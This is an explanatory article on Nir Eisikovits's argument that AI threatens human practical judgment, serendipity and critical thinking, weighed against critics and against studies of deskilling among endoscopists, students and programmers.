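# Nir Eisikovits's argument that AI's real threat is the erosion of human judgment

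## Nir Eisikovits and the two meanings of "existential threat"

Nir Eisikovits is a professor of philosophy at the University of Massachusetts Boston (UMass Boston) and the founding director of its Applied Ethics Center. He writes about war and its aftermath and, since the early 2020s, about artificial intelligence (AI). He thinks AI is unlikely to wipe out humanity. But he also thinks it threatens capacities that people value for their own sake, above all the capacity to judge, because people lose such capacities as machines leave them fewer occasions to use them. This second view is the erosion argument. Eisikovits describes the danger in it as "existential", a word others use for the danger of extinction.

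### From the ethics of war to the ethics of AI

Eisikovits came to technology late. His UMass Boston faculty page, *Nir Eisikovits*, lists a law degree and a doctorate from Boston University, completed in 2005. He then taught legal and political philosophy at Suffolk University, where he co-founded and directed a graduate programme in ethics and public policy. His first book, *Sympathizing with the Enemy* (2009), is about reconciliation and transitional justice, the study of how societies deal with atrocities after a war or dictatorship. In 2015 he published *A Theory of Truces* and co-edited a collection, *Theorizing Transitional Justice*.

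His most recent book, *Glory, Humiliation, and the Drive to War*, appeared online in December 2024 and in print in 2025. In its *Introduction* (2024), Eisikovits starts from a 1932 letter in which Albert Einstein asked Sigmund Freud what it would take for humans to stop fighting. He answers in part that two political passions, the sense of humiliation and the desire for martial glory, contribute to wars and intensify each other, and he says philosophers have mostly ignored both. In his analysis, humiliation often consists of a sense of lost status and a fear of being replaced. He tests the account on the 1973 Middle East war, the rise of the Islamic State and Russia's foreign policy over the past fifteen years.

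The Applied Ethics Center did not begin as a centre for AI either. In November 2015 the university advertised for a philosopher to direct its "new Ethics Center" from the following September. The advertisement, UMass Boston's *Associate Professor- Ethics Center*, lists many suitable subjects, from medical and business ethics to climate policy, race and education. The list includes science and technology but not AI. The Center now has two main projects, one on emerging technologies and one on public memory.

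*AI Ethics at UMass Boston* (Eisikovits and Stubbs, 2025) is a conversation between Eisikovits and his colleague Alec Stubbs for a university publication. In it, Eisikovits traced the Center's work on AI to a meeting some years earlier with James Hughes, a bioethicist and sociologist who also works at UMass Boston. Hughes directs the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), which he founded in 2005 with the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Eisikovits called Hughes a "techno progressive", someone who wants to use technology for socially progressive ends, and himself "a bit of a techno skeptic". The two liked arguing with each other and decided to set up a partnership between the institute and the Center.

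Much of the partnership's money and effort has gone into fellowships for younger researchers. Stubbs held the first, from 2022 to 2024, and researched automation and the future of work. Cody Turner began the next in autumn 2024 to study brain-machine interfaces, devices such as Neuralink's that connect a brain to a computer. The newest programme, listed in IEET's *Research Programs* as running from 2026 to 2028, deals with military uses of AI. Members of the Center and the institute have also written policy papers on AI in higher education, the metaverse (shared virtual worlds for work and play) and chatbots as therapists.

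Eisikovits has done most of his own research through a project he calls "AI and experience". He works on it with Dan Feldman, a senior research fellow at the Center and a software engineering executive with more than forty years in the industry. In the conversation with Stubbs, Eisikovits said they are asking whether anything would be left to worry about if engineers and lawmakers solved the familiar problems of fairness. One such problem is algorithmic bias, where a system trained on records of past decisions repeats the prejudices in them.

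The supposition separates the erosion argument from most writing about the ethics of AI. Take a bank that buys software to decide on loans. A critic concerned with justice wants to know whether the software turns down applicants because of their race or postcode, and if an audit shows that it does not, that critic's objection is met. Eisikovits's objection would still stand, because he is concerned with what happens to the loan officers, who no longer weigh applications. Improving the software would not meet his objection and may even make the problem worse, since people have more reason to hand decisions to software that decides well.

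He gave Stubbs three examples of what might be left to worry about. The first is that the spread of automated decisions could undermine everyday practical judgment, the weighing of the particulars of a case to decide what to do. He and Feldman published a paper on this in 2022 called "AI and Phronesis". *Phronesis*, usually translated as practical wisdom, is the Greek word for the settled ability to judge well in this way. The second is that effective and fair decisions by machines might undermine the philosophical grounds for human rights, which Eisikovits holds are tied to human capacities for rationality and decision-making. The third comes from a newer project with Stubbs on AI as a "wish-fulfillment machine" that takes the friction out of life. Their cases include chatbot friends, "grief-bots" (which imitate a dead person for the bereaved) and generative AI that removes the drudgery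 from creative work.

The Center also set up Tech Talk with the City of Boston, a programme for teenagers on the social and psychological effects of technology. Daniel Bryan, who coordinated the Mayor's Youth Council for the city, described the pilot in a memo to Eisikovits, *Tech Literacy Initiative Conclusion Memo* (2024). The city offered ten places to the council's sixty members, all of high-school age. Between March and May 2024, participants attended four workshops with university staff, on privacy, on AI and writing, on chatbots, and on robots and employment. Eisikovits led the chatbot workshop, where the students debated whether a person could befriend, or even love, a chatbot. Bryan thought the programme filled a gap, because technology was changing faster than school curricula.

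Eisikovits and Hughes also argue about new technologies for a wider audience on their podcast, *Prosthetic Gods*, which comes out every other week. They advertise it with the line "A tech optimist and a Luddite walk into a bar". The Luddites were English textile workers who smashed machines in the 1810s, and the name now means anyone hostile to new technology. Eisikovits seems to use it partly as a joke, since "a bit of a techno skeptic" is much milder. Episodes have covered humanoid robots, Buddhism and the self, the role of disgust in morality, and the dispute between the AI company Anthropic and the Pentagon. He has another book coming, *How to Argue About the Future*, whose subtitle describes it as a debate between an optimist and a skeptic.

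Eisikovits's books on war are connected to his essays on AI, but the connection explains less about the essays than one might expect. In the book on glory he discusses machines that let soldiers kill from a distance, and considers how technology changes the role of humiliation in people's lives. With Jake Burley, a junior research fellow at the Center, he has written a paper on whether workplace automation is a valid analogy for "political replacement", and he also sees the fear of replacement as central to humiliation. With Alan Zebek, a doctoral candidate, he has written on autonomous weapons and the lessons of Ukraine. The Center and the institute made the connection explicit when they advertised IEET's *Future of Democracy, Conflict and War Postdoctoral Fellowship*, which includes the question of how AI changes "the culture of war". All of this concerns AI as a weapon or as a source of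 political resentment. When Eisikovits told Stubbs where the work on capacities came from, he began with Hughes and did not mention the books on war.

### The essay of July 2023

The best-known statement of his position is a short essay, *AI is an existential threat – just not the way you think*, published by The Conversation, a website where academics write for the public and whose articles other outlets can reprint. *Fortune* ran the essay on 7 July 2023 under a new headline, which began *The 'existential danger' from AI isn't like an atomic bomb* and added that it "will just make you question your humanity". *Scientific American* ran it on 12 July under the original title, with a subheading that described the risk as "more philosophical than apocalyptic".

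Eisikovits was responding to warnings about AI that followed OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in late 2022. By the spring of 2023, executives and safety researchers were exchanging estimates of "P(doom)", the probability that AI would cause a large-scale catastrophe. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published a one-sentence statement. Its signatories declared that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war.

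The sentence drew its force from its signatories. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), they included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, both winners of the Turing Award, computer science's highest honour, and the heads of three leading AI companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. No leader from Meta signed. The organisation specified in the release that it meant "advanced, future AI systems", and its director, Dan Hendrycks, compared the situation with the years before COVID-19, when few members of the public thought about pandemics.

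Eisikovits answered with two claims. The first is that such fears are "overblown and misdirected". These are separate charges, and someone could accept either and reject the other. "Overblown" means that the catastrophe is much less likely than the signatories suppose. He argued this from what AI could and could not do in 2023, and he called the best-known disaster scenario science fiction. (In that scenario, which comes from Bostrom, the co-founder of Hughes's institute, an AI system with the task of making paper clips goes to destructive lengths to find raw material.) "Misdirected" means that people are worrying about the wrong thing, and he closed the essay by complaining that visions of cataclysm "obscure these more subtle costs".

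Before raising his own worry, Eisikovits acknowledged other harms from AI: deepfakes (convincing fake video or audio of real people), criminals who clone voices, and bias in systems that recommend whom to hire or who should get a loan. He agreed that these are big problems and that policymakers should deal with them, but he wrote that they had been around for a while and were "hardly cataclysmic".

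His second claim is that AI does pose a danger that is "existential in the philosophical rather than apocalyptic sense". He names three things that people stand to lose.

Eisikovits began with judgment. Humans, he wrote, are "judgment-making creatures" who weigh particulars every day to decide whom to hire, who should get a loan or what to watch. They are handing more and more of these decisions to algorithms, and they are likely to get worse at making them for lack of practice.

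The next loss is serendipity, finding something valuable by accident and valuing the accident. People like to look back on how they stumbled on a place, a person or a pastime that came to matter to them. Recommendation engines, the software that picks the next film or song for a user, replace chance with prediction. Serendipity is lost because these accidents become rarer, not because an ability weakens through disuse. Eisikovits had already paired this loss with the first in an essay he wrote with Feldman, "AI is killing choice and chance".

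He was more tentative about the last, critical thinking. He wrote that ChatGPT was in the process of eliminating writing assignments from higher education, and that if it did, teachers would lose a key tool for teaching students to think. Students would then be at risk of never learning to reason well, though adults who already do would lose nothing.

The three losses come about in different ways, so evidence for one would not automatically support the others. Eisikovits grouped them because each affects something people consider part of a human life. He concluded that humanity would survive all three, but that "our way of existing will be impoverished".

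### Two senses of "existential"

In debates about AI, "existential risk" usually means extinction risk, the risk that AI kills all or nearly all humans. The Center for AI Safety used the word "extinction" in its one-sentence statement. Whether extinction has happened depends on how many people are alive, not on what anyone thinks about human nature.

An existential threat in Eisikovits's philosophical sense is a threat to "abilities and experiences that people consider essential to being human". He bases this definition on what people believe about themselves, not on a theory of what is in fact essential to humans. The capacity to make up one's own mind would presumably qualify, while long division, a skill that calculators made rare, would not. Unlike extinction, which allows for very little middle ground, this kind of threat can also advance by degrees. A population can be somewhat worse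 at judging than its grandparents were.

He wrote in the same passage that AI can "alter the way people view themselves", which is different from degrading what they can do. Either can happen without the other. People might become poor judges and still think they are good ones, or they might judge as well as ever but stop believing that it matters after watching machines do it faster. The definition above covers the loss of the ability or experience itself, and the erosion argument depends on that sense of "existential threat".

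Either threat could come true without the other. Imagine a country in 2100 where everyone is healthy and safe, but software has chosen every employee, tenant and school for so long that no one could make such a choice unaided. AI has killed nobody, yet people have lost something their ancestors thought essential to being human. Suppose instead that an AI system releases a virus next spring that kills everyone within a month. Until the last week, managers still interview applicants, juries still weigh testimony and friends still meet by chance in bookshops. Extinction would also end human judgment, but without eroding it first.

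Eisikovits has kept to the distinction as AI has advanced. In *Live from Cambridge*, a live 2026 episode of the podcast, he and Hughes discussed existential risk. Hughes treated catastrophe as a serious prospect, while Eisikovits was more worried about what the episode notes call a "lowercase existential threat", the erosion of what makes people distinctively human. Because the two threats are independent, finding that extinction is likelier than he thinks would not weaken his argument about erosion. He also needs a separate argument that people's judgment is eroding, since showing that the fear of extinction is overblown would not establish it.

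## Why automated decisions could weaken practical judgment

Eisikovits and Feldman made that separate argument in "AI and Phronesis", a paper on statistical machine learning that they wrote before ChatGPT. This kind of software learns from many past cases, such as loans that borrowers did or did not repay, and then sorts new cases into the same categories. The philosopher Shannon Vallor had raised a similar worry in the 2010s about "moral deskilling", the loss of moral skills when technology takes away the practice they depend on.

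### The argument in six premises

Eisikovits and Feldman do not number their premises, but the argument comes to this:

1. People acquire practical judgment by making practical judgments, and they have to go on making them to keep it.
2. For many people, a large share of the occasions for doing so arise at work.
3. AI is taking over those decisions.
4. Nothing else gives people enough practice to make up for the loss.
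5. People who judge less at work may also become worse at judging in private life.
6. Practical judgment is part of a flourishing human life, or at least part of what people value about themselves.

If the first four claims are true, people will get worse at practical judgment. The loss would be larger if the claim about private life is also true, and the claim about flourishing is why the loss would matter.

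None of the premises is about bias, because Eisikovits and Feldman expect algorithms to become fairer than people in time. In an interview with CommonWealth Beacon, a Massachusetts news outlet, Eisikovits gave the example of Microsoft, which fixed facial recognition software that had worked better on light-skinned faces after coming under pressure to do so. He thought the loss of a capacity "is much harder to address" and compared judgment to a muscle that weakens without exercise.

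The paper's main example of how practice works is a phone call from the Patrolmen's Benevolent Association, asking for money for the orphans of police officers. The woman who answers has to judge quickly whether the caller's information is reliable, what else she must pay for this month, how much she has already given to charity and how this cause compares with others. If she weighs all this well and gives the right amount for the right reasons, she is generous. If she gives nothing she is stingy, and if she bankrupts herself she is lavish. On Aristotle's account, nobody starts out generous, and people become generous by repeatedly making such decisions the way a generous person would.

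If an app reads her bank balance, rates the charities and sends each one the ideal sum, the orphans may get more than before. But she hasn't weighed any of these choices herself, so she is no closer to being generous.

Eisikovits and Feldman think software can take over decisions like this because it learns from results, much as a person corrects their judgment with experience. A learning algorithm gives weights to the features of a situation and adjusts them after each result. Aristotle required a virtuous person to act knowingly, to choose the act for its own sake and to act from a stable character, so learning this way does not make the machine virtuous. Eisikovits and Feldman claim only that the machine can replace a person's judgment in such decisions, but this is hard to reconcile with Eisikovits's view elsewhere that AI lacks broad judgment.

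### Aristotle's function argument and the case of Judge Forer

The idea that judgment is part of a flourishing life comes from Aristotle's function argument in the *Nicomachean Ethics*. People do most things for the sake of something else, as when they go to the dentist to keep their teeth healthy. Aristotle thought that people must want some highest good for its own sake, or all their striving would be futile. He called that good *eudaimonia*, often translated as "happiness" or "flourishing". He argued that a thing does well when it performs its function well, as a good shoe does when its wearer can walk in comfort. Since the human function is to use reason, human happiness must consist in using reason well. People use reason to weigh the particulars of a situation and decide which desires to act on and how far, and they acquire the virtues by doing this repeatedly.

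Eisikovits and Feldman concede that the argument has well-known problems. Striving may be futile, or it may have a point without a highest good. Carpenters and eyes have functions, but it does not follow that human beings as such have one. Happiness might also be pleasure or the satisfaction of desire, as the early utilitarians and Freud thought, so a person could be happy without judging anything.

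All of this weakens the premise about flourishing, but not the premise about practice, which is a claim about how people learn. Without the function argument, Eisikovits and Feldman are left with the claim that the ability to judge is "a large part of what people value about themselves". A survey could test that, but they cite none. This weaker claim also covers fewer people. For example, a loan officer who always hated turning applicants down might be glad to leave it to software. The function argument, if sound, would mean she is worse off however she feels about it, but under the weaker claim she has lost nothing she values.

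Lois Forer, a judge in Pennsylvania, valued practical judgment. Eisikovits and Feldman take her story from *Practical Wisdom*, a 2011 book by the psychologist Barry Schwartz and the political scientist Kenneth Sharpe. A man they call Michael lost his job, panicked about feeding his family and robbed a taxi driver with a toy gun. The minimum term was two years. Forer thought the crime was out of character and gave him eleven months, letting him work during the day and return to jail at night. He served the sentence and found a new job. But the prosecution appealed, and a higher court ordered the minimum penalty. Forer imposed it and then resigned.

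Eisikovits and Feldman admit that sentencing guidelines are not machine learning, but consider them "close enough" because both replace a person's judgment with a procedure. They think Forer left because judging had lost its meaning once she could no longer use her judgment.

Forer's case supports less of the argument than Eisikovits and Feldman suggest. She resigned with her judgment intact, so her story is evidence that people value judging, but it doesn't show whether they lose the ability through disuse. She also thought the guidelines produced an unjust result, whereas Eisikovits and Feldman suppose that the machine decides well. A closer parallel would be a judge who only had to sign off on software's recommendation of eleven months and day release for Michael. She might still find the work empty, but she would have much less reason to resign in protest.

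### Better outcomes, better jobs and more leisure

Eisikovits and Feldman consider the "important and powerful" objection that human judgment has hurt many people, including applicants whom prejudiced managers turned away. If software would treat them more fairly, the objection goes, it may be virtuous for people to hand over the decisions and let their own capacity for judgment fade. Eisikovits and Feldman reply that people do not value outcomes alone, and that society should at least discuss whether fairer results are worth losing a basic capacity.

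This leaves open how the discussion should end, and it is hard to see it ending in Eisikovits and Feldman's favour while the benefit and the loss fall on different people. The applicant gets a fair decision while the loan officer loses practice in making one, and few people would ask the applicant to accept a worse chance of a fair decision so that the officer can keep practising. The premise about private life would help their case, because if the officer also becomes a worse parent or neighbour, other people share the loss. But Eisikovits and Feldman say only that there "may well be" such an effect, and offer no evidence of it.

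Optimists about technology expect automation to free people for more sophisticated work. Eisikovits and Feldman reply that companies buy AI to produce the same amount with fewer people, so only a few workers will become strategists. They cite forecasts that a third or more of existing jobs will disappear within a generation. Eisikovits described a milder outcome to CommonWealth Beacon, in which machines take over parts of jobs more often than whole ones. If so, the effect on judgment depends on which parts they take over. Software that processes invoices may give a manager more time for judgment, while software that ranks job candidates leaves the manager less to judge.

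People might also practice judgment outside work. Eisikovits and Feldman consider apps that track sleep, diet and heart rate, which give users many new decisions to make. They reject these as a substitute because the decisions are all about oneself, and judgment develops through dealing with others. They take hobbies, art and family life more seriously, but think these could help only if governments manage to pay for widespread leisure and people use it actively. Otherwise, people could become passive and stop acting as moral agents, a condition the philosopher John Danaher calls "moral patiency". Eisikovits and Feldman see no reason to trade skills that people have now for benefits that may never arrive.

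But some of those benefits already exist. Parents decide how to deal with a child who lies, and adult children decide when a father should stop driving. The reply is also hard to reconcile with the premise about private life. If judgment is general enough that a lack of practice at work makes someone a worse parent, then practice as a parent should help maintain their judgment at work. If judgment is specific to each setting, family life cannot replace the practice lost at work, but the loss at work will not affect family life either. Eisikovits and Feldman could answer that work supplies too much of the practice for home to make up the difference. That may be right, but they don't estimate how much practice either one supplies.

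### Consulting AI without deferring to it

The philosophers Cheng-hung Tsai and Hsiu-lin Ku share the worry but think people can have both good decisions and practised judgment. They imagine a perfect superintelligence, which outperforms people at nearly every mental task and poses no risk of extinction. They then set out two principles that conflict, and a third to reconcile them:

- Epistemic fulfillment: people need to exercise their reason in order to flourish, so they should exercise it as much as possible. Tsai and Ku find this principle implicit in "AI and Phronesis".
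- Epistemic deference: a superintelligence's beliefs are more likely to be true than people's own, so people should defer to it whenever feasible. This comes from Bostrom.
- Epistemic heed: people should exercise their reason as much as possible while paying careful attention to the superintelligence's opinion.

Someone who heeds the machine works out their own answer, studies the machine's answer and the reasons for it, and compares the two. They then decide for themselves, leaning towards the machine where it is clearly better. When the answers differ, they can find out where they went wrong. Tsai and Ku defend this effort even when the machine is right anyway, comparing it to walking or running for exercise when faster transport is available.

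This is a good answer to the premise that nothing makes up for the lost practice, but only for people who can choose how to use the machine. A doctor who writes down a diagnosis before opening the software will stay in practice. But a bank automates lending to avoid paying someone to think through each application, and heeding would cancel that saving. Tsai and Ku themselves cite research showing that people tend to trust AI even when its advice is wrong, so heeding may be hard even for people who want to do it.

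In *Against Moral Deference*, Jinglong Yang (2026) goes further and argues that working with AI could improve people's judgment. Yang, an undergraduate at Vanderbilt University, writes about artificial moral agents, hypothetical systems that would choose their own ethical standards and act on them in new situations without supervision. Aristotle held that people are responsible for an action only if it was up to them and they knew what they were doing. Yang thinks an advanced machine could meet the first condition, because it could weigh and revise its goals, but not the second, because understanding what matters morally requires feelings such as fear, pity and shame. A robot firefighter could give saving lives the highest priority without understanding why a preventable death is tragic. Punishing it would make no more sense than kicking a rock that had rolled downhill and injured someone.

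So humans would remain responsible for whatever they did on the machine's advice, and Yang thinks this gives them a strong incentive to keep thinking. He adds a calculation about reliability. If a machine gets each moral judgment right 95% of the time, the chance that it gets five in a row right is 0.95⁵, or about 77%, and for ten it is about 60%. (This assumes that the errors are independent and that nobody corrects one along the way.)

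Yang expects two benefits if people are in charge. On a hospital committee that allocates organs, AI could compile records and estimate survival, leaving members more time to weigh length of life against quality of life. They would also have to work out why whenever its recommendation differed from theirs.

Yang disputes the assumption that people will defer to AI, which underlies the premise that AI is taking over decisions. Responsibility gives people a reason not to defer, but they may not act on it. Yang considers a comparison with someone who stays in an armchair despite knowing a walk would do them good, and replies that moral decisions have higher stakes. But doctors also face high stakes and are answerable for their mistakes. *Augmentation or erosion* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, describes a trial in which a model's wrong advice misled physicians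 trained in AI literacy.

Yang would also let machines do routine tasks for everyone except children, who need the practice. New employees need practice too. A junior loan officer presumably learns to handle hard applications by first handling many ordinary ones, which are the easiest to automate.

### Evidence from endoscopists

The premise that people lose a skill when they stop using it can be tested, and the most direct evidence from working medical professionals comes from colonoscopy. During the procedure, a doctor searches the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can now mark suspected growths on the screen.

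Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021. The centres switched it on or off according to the date, so doctors still did some examinations without it. The researchers compared 795 unaided colonoscopies from the three months before the introduction with 648 from the three months after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

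The study was observational, and other things changed while it was under way. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists, and total examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggested that this heavier workload could have lowered detection by itself. In the later period, doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, no better than they had done without it before, although AI raised detection by about eight points in randomised trials. That result is consistent with a heavier workload or a different mix of patients, either of which would lower detection with or without AI.

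Osmani also doubted that doctors with an average of 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and thought they might have changed their habits instead. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues, 2025), a letter about the study, proposed a similar explanation, "skill reallocation". When AI reliably watches for growths, doctors may spend less effort on that and more on exposing the whole bowel lining or deciding what to do about a growth. The letter recommended regular practice with the AI switched off. In their reply to this letter and other criticism, the Polish researchers pointed out that automation has weakened pilots' manual flying skills, but they described their own study as "hypothesis-generating".

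A changed habit should reverse once the AI is gone, and a Norwegian trial looked at what happens then. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. (Yuichi Mori worked on the Polish study too.) They counted the examinations in which doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres:

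| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group performed significantly better or worse afterwards than before. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish doctors did worse because they were still using AI on other days, and that the effect fades once doctors stop using it. But their trial could have missed a small decline, and some of the less experienced doctors did few examinations in the last phase. The trial also ran for more than three years, so ordinary learning could have hidden a loss of skill.

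The evidence from Japan is also mixed. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an October 2025 editorial, describes a three-year, single-centre study by Okumura and colleagues in which detection without AI did not decline and doctors who were already good at finding adenomas improved. The letter *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026) notes that, in the same data, doctors found invasive cancer more than twice as often in examinations without AI. It attributes this to AI drawing their attention to trivial growths, which would be a harm from using AI rather than a loss of skill.

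The best evidence that doctors lose this skill comes from one study with serious confounders, and the trial that tested doctors after the AI was removed found no lasting loss. Neither study fully tests the erosion argument, because the doctors kept examining patients and had help with only part of the task, on some days or for some months. The loan officer in Eisikovits's example stops deciding altogether, perhaps for the rest of her career, and might lose much more.

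Finding an adenoma is also a different skill from practical judgment. It depends on visual attention, and a laboratory can confirm whether the doctor was right. Practical judgment involves noticing things too, as when Forer noticed that Michael had panicked and that his gun was a toy. But she then had to decide how heavily each fact should weigh against the seriousness of robbery, and no test could have confirmed her answer. The nearest equivalent in a colonoscopy clinic might be deciding whether a frail 85-year-old should have the procedure, which none of these researchers measured.

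Sánchez also separates detection from open-ended reasoning, and found only one randomised trial of the latter. Physicians with access to GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, scored 76% on written cases, against 74% for those without it. The model alone scored 92%. The trial measured whether AI helped the physicians while they had access to it. To find out whether practical judgment fades, researchers would have to test how well people such as judges or loan officers decide cases unaided, before and after years of automation, and agree in advance on what counts as a good decision.

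## Learning, chance encounters and human company

The endoscopists in those trials had learned to find growths long before they had AI. Students have no such skill to rely on, so if a chatbot does the work that would have taught them, they may never notice what they failed to learn.

### Learning by doing the work

In July 2023, Eisikovits raised this kind of worry about writing assignments. A lecturer sets a 2,000-word essay on Hobbes so that each student will find a claim, defend it and discover contradictions in their own argument. ChatGPT can produce the essay without the student doing any of this.

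In *The greatest risk of AI in higher education isn't cheating*, Eisikovits and Burley (2026) extend the worry from one kind of assignment to the whole university. They describe universities as "systems of practice", in which people learn to teach and do research by doing both. A doctoral student might mark first-year papers, lead a discussion group and clean the data for someone else's experiment. Like the junior loan officer's ordinary applications, this routine work is the easiest to hand to AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. If universities did so, courses and publications would keep appearing, but fewer people would learn how to produce them. Undergraduates would lose similar practice if they handed over drafting, working through confusion and revising weak arguments.

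Eisikovits and Burley admit that this is no loss to someone who thinks universities exist to produce degrees and discoveries. They think universities are also valuable because they develop people with expertise and judgment. They could have added that producing discoveries requires such people too, because as long as the machines make mistakes, someone has to be able to tell a sound paper from a bad one.

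Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) tested the claim about students in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, giving nearly a thousand high-school students different kinds of help with mathematics. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, the trial took place in about fifty classrooms at a Turkish school in autumn 2023, over four 90-minute sessions. One group practised with textbooks and notes. Another had GPT Base, which worked like ordinary ChatGPT, and a third had GPT Tutor, which gave teacher-designed hints but withheld solutions.

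Both tools improved the students' practice work, by 48% for GPT Base and 127% for GPT Tutor. When the researchers took the tools away, students who had practised with GPT Base scored 17% lower than those who had never had AI, while those who had used GPT Tutor largely avoided this harm. Many students had used GPT Base as a "crutch". Any improvement that carried over to unaided work was far smaller than 127%, so good practice grades were a poor guide to what students had learned with either tool.

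In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) found a similar effect among programmers. They recruited 52 software engineers, mostly junior, who used the programming language Python every week but had never used Trio, a Python library for running several tasks at once. Everyone had 35 minutes to build two features with Trio, and a random half had an AI assistant that could write the correct code on request. All the engineers then took a quiz without AI. According to Anthropic, which ran the study, those who had used the assistant averaged 50% and the others 67%, with the widest gap on questions about finding errors. The engineers with AI finished the coding about two minutes faster, but the difference was not statistically significant.

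The researchers also watched screen recordings to see how people in the AI group had used the assistant:

| Use of the assistant | People | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions about the code | 2 | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors | 7 | 65% |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% |
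| Began with questions, then handed over all the coding | 4 | 35% |
| Relied on it to find and fix errors | 4 | 24% |

Half of these people did about as well as the engineers without AI, or better. But the groups are tiny, and, as *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out, people chose how to use the assistant. Engineers who asked about concepts might have learned more anyway. The school trial is stronger evidence on this point because the researchers decided who got hints and who could get answers.

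Essay-writing is closer to Eisikovits's original worry, but in one experiment students who could use AI for it did better on a test afterwards. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as carbon capture, and write an essay on it. Half could use AI. On a test without AI straight afterwards, those students scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the control group, which averaged 56.3%. A week later they were still 3.9 points ahead, though this was only marginally significant (p = 0.068). Some of the first gain may be due to cheating, since students with AI broke the test rules more often. Excluding those who admitted breaking the rules roughly halves the effect, from 0.28 standard deviations to 0.15. Nobody broke the rules in the test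 a week later.

How students used AI seems to have mattered here too. Most asked it to explain things. The 9% of AI users who only had it do the work for them handed in essays that graders rated 1.5 standard deviations above the control group's. When these students wrote without AI a week later, the advantage was gone. There were only a handful of them, though, and they chose how to use the tool.

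The study fixed how long students worked, which they normally decide for themselves. At home, a student who has an essay after five minutes can stop working. Contractor and Reyes cite research on Chinese secondary students in which AI mainly harmed those who finished their homework fastest. AI users who spent as long on homework as other students scored just as well in exams. Across 14 other experiments, Contractor and Reyes found that AI raised test scores by an average of 0.19 standard deviations, although many of these experiments tested specially designed tutors, not ordinary chatbots.

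The mechanism behind Eisikovits's worry is real, but the harm is avoidable. People tend to learn less when a machine does the work for them, but they often learn as much as before or more when they use it to understand the work. Whether students as a whole lose out depends on which they do when unsupervised, and they are most tempted to let the machine do the work when an assignment is dull and due the next day.

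None of these experiments measured whether people learn to reason, which is what Eisikovits worries about. Knowing how carbon capture works is different from being able to build an argument, and 35 minutes is a small part of a degree. Lecturers can still teach with essays despite ChatGPT if students write them in a supervised room without AI, as Contractor and Reyes had theirs do for 20 minutes. But a student can't spend three weeks drafting and revising in a supervised room, and that is the kind of work Eisikovits and Burley most want to protect.

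Eisikovits and Burley fear that universities will stop giving research tasks to doctoral students and junior academics. This claim remains untested, because the experiments studied people who already had a task. Whether universities do this depends on what they decide to fund, and better chatbots would make it more likely.

### Recommendation engines and predictable people

Eisikovits and Feldman describe the loss of chance in their 2021 essay for The Conversation, *AI is killing choice and chance*. They begin with older technologies that changed the people who used them. Printing ended traditions of oral storytelling, and drivers with satellite navigation rarely get lost but have become worse at finding their own way.

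A recommendation engine uses a person's past choices to estimate what they will probably like next. It shows them those options, and what they choose becomes data for the next estimate. Someone who has watched four Scandinavian crime dramas, for example, will be shown a fifth. Eisikovits and Feldman see "some risk" that people's pasts will limit their options in this way, much as social media can surround people with opinions they already hold.

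They concede that a machine can search far more films and books than any person has time for. This supports a reply they do not pursue, which is that recommenders may widen what people find. Many of these systems compare users with one another, so they can suggest something a person has never tried because others with similar tastes enjoyed it. A teenager in a town with one small bookshop might discover Georgian polyphonic singing this way, and would be unlikely to come across it by accident. Even without recommendations, many people keep to what they know, rereading the same novelist and ordering the same dish.

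Recommenders could narrow or widen people's choices, and the effect could differ between a music service and a news feed. To find out, researchers would have to compare the variety of what similar people choose with and without recommendations. Eisikovits and Feldman offer no such comparison, so their claim that recommenders narrow people's choices is a plausible guess.

Wider choice would not fully answer them, because they also value chance itself. A couple who met because one of them boarded the wrong train have a story that they would not have if an app had matched them equally well. But it's unclear how much of this a recommender destroys. The teenager did not expect to hear Georgian singing and may remember the evening as a stroke of luck, although the company's software had predicted it would go well. This loss is also easier to reverse than a loss of skill. Anyone can close the app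 and walk into a bookshop, and a company could add some random films to its suggestions.

The essay's larger claim is that algorithms will get better at forecasting what people do, until large parts of everyday life are "utterly predictable". Eisikovits and Feldman connect this with human rights, which they trace to the idea that human beings are "majestic, unpredictable, self-governing agents" whose freedoms the state must guarantee. They ask whether political institutions would still protect those rights in the same way if people turned out to be easy to predict. Eisikovits later wrote a paper on the subject, *AI and the Grounds for Human Rights*.

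The essay does not distinguish between two reasons people can become more predictable. Their behaviour may become more repetitive, or forecasts may improve while their behaviour stays the same. A woman whose husband knows what she will order in any restaurant is still free to choose, and she would be just as free if software knew it too.

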